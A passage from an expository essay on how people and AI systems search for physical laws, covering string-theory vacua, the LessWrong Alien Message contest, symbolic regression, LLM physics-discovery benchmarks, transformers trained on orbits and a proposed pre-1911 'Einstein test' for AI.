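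A model with the right particles must also give them the right masses. In 2024 Andrei Constantin and colleagues used neural networks to calculate the numbers that determine quark masses in one such model. Each choice of shape took about half a day on a 12-core processor. In 2021 Mehmet Demirtas and colleagues found a vacuum with a cosmological constant smaller than 10⁻¹²³ in magnitude, though it is negative, unlike ours. They did this by choosing fluxes for which the large contributions cancel. None of these searches has found a vacuum with both the measured particle masses and the measured cosmological constant.

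### The Alien Message contest

In late June 2022 a LessWrong user turned the premise of *That Alien Message* into a test. The post, *Contest*, offered a binary file, supposedly from aliens, and gave readers two weeks to work out together what process had generated it. The organiser wrote that this would be easy with Solomonoff induction, but that it was unclear whether minds with limited computing power could do it.

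The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, about 134,000 bits in all. It began 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, and a simple rule produced the rest. The rule works through the list and adds new numbers to its end. If either of the next two numbers, x and y, has an absolute value above 2, it adds x/2 and moves on by one place. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves on by two. The first two pairs both contain 2.1, so the first two additions are 0.65 and 1.05. The next pair, −0.5 and 0.65, gives 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

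Readers solved it in two days. Some noticed that the bytes nearly repeated in groups of eight, which suggested a standard computer format for decimal numbers. Others saw that a number was often followed by its negative, or was half of an earlier one. A user called harfe used these clues to write a short Python program that reproduced the file exactly. A standard compression program had shrunk the file only to 59 percent of its size, so it had failed to exploit nearly all of this structure.

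harfe's program is roughly 350 characters long, or 2,800 bits. Even if a better notation cut this to 500 bits, a computer made from the whole observable universe couldn't find it by brute force. The contest is therefore a real, if small, success for guided search, and the organiser counted it as a point for "the power of intelligence to unravel weird-but-structured data".

The entrants recovered the whole process, but the file lacked most of what makes physics difficult. In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser concedes that the file was too easy, because it used a well-known format and contained the system's entire run instead of a few measurements of something much larger. The numbers also had no noise. The format still misled some people, apparently because they expected aliens to use something stranger. One sceptic complained that his doubts had been about files with less trivial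 encodings.

*Challenge*, a post that soon followed, set a harder puzzle. Its program was about as long as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, and thought the first puzzle had been easy because each number depended on only two earlier ones. The length of a law is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, as in the universe with a cipher for its law.

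### Assumptions and the size of the space

These searches can be compared in bits, because picking out one candidate takes about 3.3 bits for every factor of ten in the size of the space.

| Search | What people fixed beforehand | Size of the space | How they covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-like automata | A square grid, two states, a rule that counts 8 neighbours | 18 bits | Ran every rule |
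| Similar automata with 24 neighbours | The same, with a wider neighbourhood | 50 bits | Yin sampled 10,000 rules |
| Quijote | All the laws and every ingredient | About 46 bits (seven numbers, 100 values each) | Ran about 7,000 settings and interpolated |
| The 2013 string scan | String theory and one type of model | About 133 bits | Excluded most models in bulk |
| All string vacua | String theory | 1,661 bits or more | Explored small corners |
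| The Alien Message | No stated form for the rule | Up to about 2,800 bits | Guessed from patterns in the data |

The 18-bit space is the only one in the table that anyone searched by running every candidate, and it is that small because people had already decided almost everything about the rule. At Yin's speed of 118 milliseconds per rule, the 50-bit family would take about four million years on one workstation. *Gliders on Aperiodic Monotilings* (2026), which studies automata on tilings that never repeat, has a similar cutoff, enumerating families of 10,000 to 100,000 rules and using a genetic algorithm for larger ones.

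In the larger spaces, searchers succeeded when they could learn from a partly correct answer. A slightly wrong matter density gives slightly wrong galaxies, and a string model with some of the right particles can be a step towards a better one. Entrants in the contest could recognise the number format before they knew anything about the rule. Wolfram assumed less about physics than the cosmologists or string theorists did, and his simplest families of rules are small enough to enumerate, but his search lacks this advantage because nobody can run a rule far enough to tell whether it is nearly right.

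## Systems that infer physical laws from data

A program can start from the data and build a formula that fits, instead of generating universes and comparing each with the data. This is symbolic regression, which is NP-hard in general but often works on the equations of physics. How much a success proves depends on what people gave the program beforehand, which may include the right variables, a list of operations or part of the physics.

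### Formulas from measurements

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program, later sold as Eureqa, that found laws of motion for real laboratory devices. The hardest was a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Schmidt and Lipson tracked its motion and gave the program the angles and angular velocities of the two arms, along with arithmetic operations, sines and cosines to build formulas from. The program started with random formulas, kept the best and bred new ones from them.

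It looked for quantities that stay constant as the device moves, such as energy. But some formulas are constant whatever the device does. For any angle θ, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1. To exclude these, the program scored each formula by what it implied about how one variable changes when another does. For a single pendulum of length L with angular velocity ω, the energy is proportional to

ω²/2 − (g/L) cos θ.

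If this quantity stays constant, a small change in θ must come with a change in ω that is −(g/L) sin θ / ω times as large, which can be checked against the data. The trivial formula makes no prediction about ω, so it gets no credit.

The program took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores to analyze the double pendulum. Starting from formulas it had already found for simpler devices cut this to seven or eight hours. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer objected in 2012 that the scoring rule already contained Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law. If they are right, the program found the formula for the pendulum's energy with the help of a general theory of motion that its makers had supplied without saying so.

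In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested a program called AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all 100, while Eureqa recovered 71. Each problem was a table of numbers calculated from the equation, with one column for each relevant variable and a note of its units.

For Newton's law of gravitation, the table had nine input columns: the constant G, two masses and six coordinates. The program used the units to reduce these to six ratios. It then trained a neural network to fit the table and tested the network for symmetries. The tests showed that some coordinates mattered only through their differences, which left four variables, and that the dependence on the masses could be separated out as a factor. The program solved the two remaining pieces by fitting polynomials to them.

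This is a strong example of guided search, because the program found most of the structure itself. But the column for G gave the program a lot of information about the formula, through units that nobody could have known before Newton's law. G is measured in newtons times metres squared per kilogram squared, so the only way to get a force from G, masses and distances is to multiply G by two masses and divide by two distances.

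Pablo Lemos and colleagues worked on a problem closer to Newton's own. They trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the force it had learned. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation, along with the masses of the bodies, which they hadn't given the network. They did supply Newton's second and third laws, and the assumption that the force doesn't depend on where the system is or which way it faces.

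The positions came from a NASA service that calculates them using a model that includes relativity and is fitted to observations. In the data, Mercury's orbit therefore turned about 13 arcseconds more over the 30 years than Newton's theory predicts. The method still returned Newton's law, as we would expect, because it prefers short formulas and the discrepancy is so small.

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent program, designed to start with less prior knowledge, that works through simulated experiments with objects such as balls and springs. It receives positions, times and the settings of each experiment, but no concept of mass, energy or force. It defines such concepts itself when they simplify its formulas and reuses them in later experiments. In this way it arrives at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. The phrase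 "without Prior Physical Knowledge" in the paper's subtitle is accurate for the concepts, but people chose experiments that isolate one effect at a time and told the program which objects to track.

### Language models in altered worlds

Newton's law appears many times in the text used to train a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, so asking the model to find the law in a table of forces mostly tests memory. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) criticizes older benchmarks for symbolic regression for this reason. LLM-SRBench, from 2025, tries to avoid the problem with 239 equations that either put a known law into an unfamiliar form or add invented terms to it. The benchmark's paper reported that the best system recovered 31.5 percent. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) took extra care to stop the AI judge from altering the constants in the true equation, and every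 method it tested scored in single digits.

A language model can also steer an ordinary search program instead of writing equations itself. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares the two approaches on AI Feynman's equations. With a model steering the search, 95.8 percent of predictions fell within 10 percent of the right value, compared with 92.2 percent for the search program alone and 89.2 percent when the model wrote the equations. These differences are small compared with the variation in the results, and a prediction can be accurate even if the formula is wrong. But steering used only about a fifth as much model-generated text as writing equations.

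Other benchmarks let the model do experiments. NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and each task uses an altered version of a familiar law. The model might choose two masses and a distance, for example, and receive the force between them. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the benchmark mainly scores whether the submitted equation is equivalent to the true one. The best models solved roughly 30 percent of the complex tasks, and a little noise in the measurements halved their performance.

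Those figures come from a summary in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a test in which the model must also work out what kind of law it is looking for. The test has 22 simulated worlds, some with invisible matter, an extra dimension or a force that periodically reverses. The model places particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions with 5 percent noise. It then submits a program for the law and an explanation in words. It passes if its predictions for new particles are within 10 percent, by a normalised measure of squared error, and another AI model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 against a physicist's notes.

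| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts | Mean explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.5 passed more than twenty times as many worlds in one attempt as GPT-5.4, the previous version. The table dates from spring 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so current systems would probably do better.

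GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gave slightly worse explanations than Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, although its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving at both, and it did better with experiments it had designed than with random ones. Both models did badly in worlds with hidden structure, such as dark matter or three kinds of particle. This weakness matters because the missing laws of physics may well involve things nobody has thought to measure.

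Here too, the makers gave the model a lot of help. They gave it the positions of labelled particles rather than pixels, let it use a program to fit the constants in its law, and told it that the physics may be strange. Some of the newer tests remove a little of this help. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts the model in a room with three balls and a grey tile that has no effect, and changes one law at a time.

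*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts by a small Google model on NewtonBench. The most common error was a claim that the model's own measurements didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, the model had detected that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues then gave models a running record of every hypothesis and the results for and against it. This raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9 percent relative to the best alternative method, so some of the failures come from poor tracking of hypotheses and evidence rather than a lack of ideas.

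A system can also fail because its data don't contain the answer, which is the same issue as the evidence premise. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) argues that existing systems never check whether this is why they failed. Its test keeps the law fixed and changes only how the observations are made, so that the data determine the law in one version and provably can't in the other.

### A network that predicts orbits

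All these systems are designed to produce a formula. A network that only learns to predict might still contain the law in some form. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

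To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues retrained copies of it on small new tasks. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which they call the state, determine how the bodies will move. In each task, the network had to learn a simple function of the state from 100 examples. If it organised orbits by their state, it should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

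They then retrained the model to output the force on a planet. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted forces that pointed in the wrong directions for the rest. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to find a formula for the predicted strength of the force in terms of the two masses and the distance. The formula could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, and could contain up to 20 symbols, which is more than enough for m₁m₂/r².

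Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't contain the distance.

This might show only that the test was too hard, so Vafa and colleagues ran it on a very simple method that was given the true state and looked up the two most similar examples for each new case. Symbolic regression on the method's answers found Newton's law all five times.

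The planets' masses don't explain the network's failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the network couldn't have learned that mass from the orbit, because a light planet's orbit around a heavy star doesn't depend on it. But the retraining data included two force values from every system in the test, and the masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance, and it hadn't. The five formulas are probably not laws that the network contains in any sense, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, even a meaningless one when the numbers follow no simple rule.

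Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in an orbit and ten of the force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. All three models had certainly been trained on text about the inverse-square law, but it seems they didn't recognise it in the data.

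### Changing the training

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Its internal map of space was still badly distorted after 20 billion words of training, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

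Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so the network would learn to recover from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. To see what it had learned, they checked whether a weighted sum of its internal numbers reproduced some physical quantity.

When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When it was given two, they encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) but the ellipse only roughly. The network had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits in the first case and something like Newton's in the second.

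The second result is less surprising than it sounds. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, the next one is approximately

2r₂ − r₁ + a t²,

where a is the acceleration and t the time between positions. A network that sees only r₁ and r₂ can't predict well unless it calculates a, and in this experiment every star had the same mass, so a depended on position alone. By limiting the network to two positions, Liu and colleagues had told it that the law concerns acceleration, which was one of Newton's main discoveries. They acknowledge that the network doesn't output an equation, and that their check works only for someone who already knows which quantity to look for.

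*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network that learned from simulated orbits without any physical labels. Frequencies in its internal numbers varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. The idea of comparing the frequencies with the sizes of the orbits came from people, not the network.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and added other kinds of help. One version was also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The results varied widely between training runs, but the version trained on angular momentum did better in all five direct comparisons.

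Another version received positions relative to the star and had to predict how its internal description of each planet would change. After retraining on 25 force values per orbit, it predicted the direction of the force more accurately than the plain network. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force averaged 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network, where 1 would be perfect. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of nearly 60 degrees, so the network was still far from Newton's law. This result comes from a single training run.

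### Predicting without the law

A model's predictions can improve without its physics improving. Liu and colleagues' network made its best long-range forecasts when it had the long memory, although its representation of the force was then poorer. When Christou and colleagues added a component that uses the distances between bodies in its calculations, the squared error of the forecasts fell by two thirds, but the predicted planets conserved angular momentum less well.

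For a single planet and its star, Kepler's ellipses predict the orbit as well as Newton's law does. But Newton's law also covers the Moon, comets, falling apples and the small pulls of the planets on each other, while a curve fitted to the past positions of Mars covers only Mars. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary clockwork neural network in Kepler's day that draws a smooth path through a planet's recorded positions. The network could be very accurate without representing the Sun or an orbit.

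Program length can measure the difference. At 16 bits per number, the network of Vafa and colleagues takes up about 1.7 billion bits. A program that applies Newton's law to the same orbits would take a few thousand bits, plus the starting positions, velocities and masses for each solar system. The ideal search would therefore rank the law's program far above the network. Training, by contrast, adjusts a fixed set of numbers until the predictions are good, without searching for the shortest program. A great many sets of values can give good predictions, so a network could win the LessWrong bet on video without containing a law that anyone could extract.

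### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a test of whether an AI can make the highest kind of discovery. Researchers would train the AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A library from 1911 would contain most of what Einstein needed for general relativity. He had published special relativity in 1905 and his closed-room argument about gravity and acceleration in 1907. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry in 1908. Riemann's mathematics of curved spaces was more than 50 years old, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned it into a practical way to calculate, and astronomers knew about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half of what his finished theory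 predicts.

The test therefore covers the last four years of the work. Physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of space-time, and the equations that describe how matter produces that curvature. Even Einstein published the wrong equations in 1913. An AI couldn't use the later derivation from a massless spin-2 particle, because that requires quantum theory from after 1911. It would also have to reject simpler rivals, such as the theory Gunnar Nordström proposed in 1912 and 1913, which made gravity consistent with special relativity without curving space-time. Mercury's orbit was almost the only observation available then that counted against Nordström's theory.

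Some people have already trained models on old text. Michael Hla trained one on text written before 1900. Discovering general relativity would be much harder for this model because it would have to discover special relativity first. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained one with a 1930 cutoff. That is too late for a test on general relativity, which was in textbooks by then, but the model could be tested on later discoveries, such as the neutron in 1932 or nuclear fission in 1938.

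The main danger is that later knowledge leaks into the training text. A scan of a book from 1890 may include an introduction from 1960, and catalogues sometimes list a later edition under the date of the first. A single sentence saying that matter curves space would give away the idea the test is about. Developers also usually train a model to answer questions by showing it sample conversations, which could contain later ideas if a modern person or AI wrote them.

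The person who asks the questions can also give away the answer. "Could gravity be a property of geometry?" is a much easier question than "What is gravity?" Choosing among the answers can give it away too. Someone who reads a thousand replies and picks the one that resembles Einstein's theory has added about 10 bits of information that the model didn't have.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies now use to train their best models, so a model might fail because it was trained on too little text to reason well about anything.

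Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot make leaps of this kind. Einstein described the leap in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. He drew sense experiences as a line at the bottom of the page and the axioms of a theory at the top. Predictions follow logically from the axioms, but he thought the axioms could be reached from experience only by intuition, not by logic.

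Einstein was right that data don't logically imply a theory, but a machine might still find one. Brute-force search could do it without intuition, but would need an impossible amount of computation. A language model would need to guess good axioms much more often than chance, and the DiscoverPhysics results suggest that the best models can do this to some extent. They worked out unfamiliar laws in up to half of the worlds, although physicists had designed those worlds with concepts that the models had read about. The Einstein test would show whether a model can invent a concept that isn't in its training text, if someone could run it without leaks.

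### New results from known laws

AI systems also help physicists work out the consequences of known laws. In February 2026 OpenAI and a group of physicists published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Each gluon spins in one of two ways relative to its direction of motion, which physicists label plus and minus. Textbooks said that, in the simplest approximation, the probability of an interaction with one minus gluon and the rest plus is zero. The physicists found that it isn't zero for certain arrangements of the gluons' directions of motion, and worked out very complicated formulas by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours.

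The refinement Witten credits to Claude Opus 5.5, in the work on putting the Standard Model on a computer, is of the same kind. In both cases the theory's equations were already known, and people could check the result by mathematics alone.

No calculation can show that a proposed law is true of our universe. The law has to agree with measurements, and do so better than its rivals. An AI that is very good at deriving consequences would still help a great deal, because much of the work of testing a theory is calculating what it predicts.
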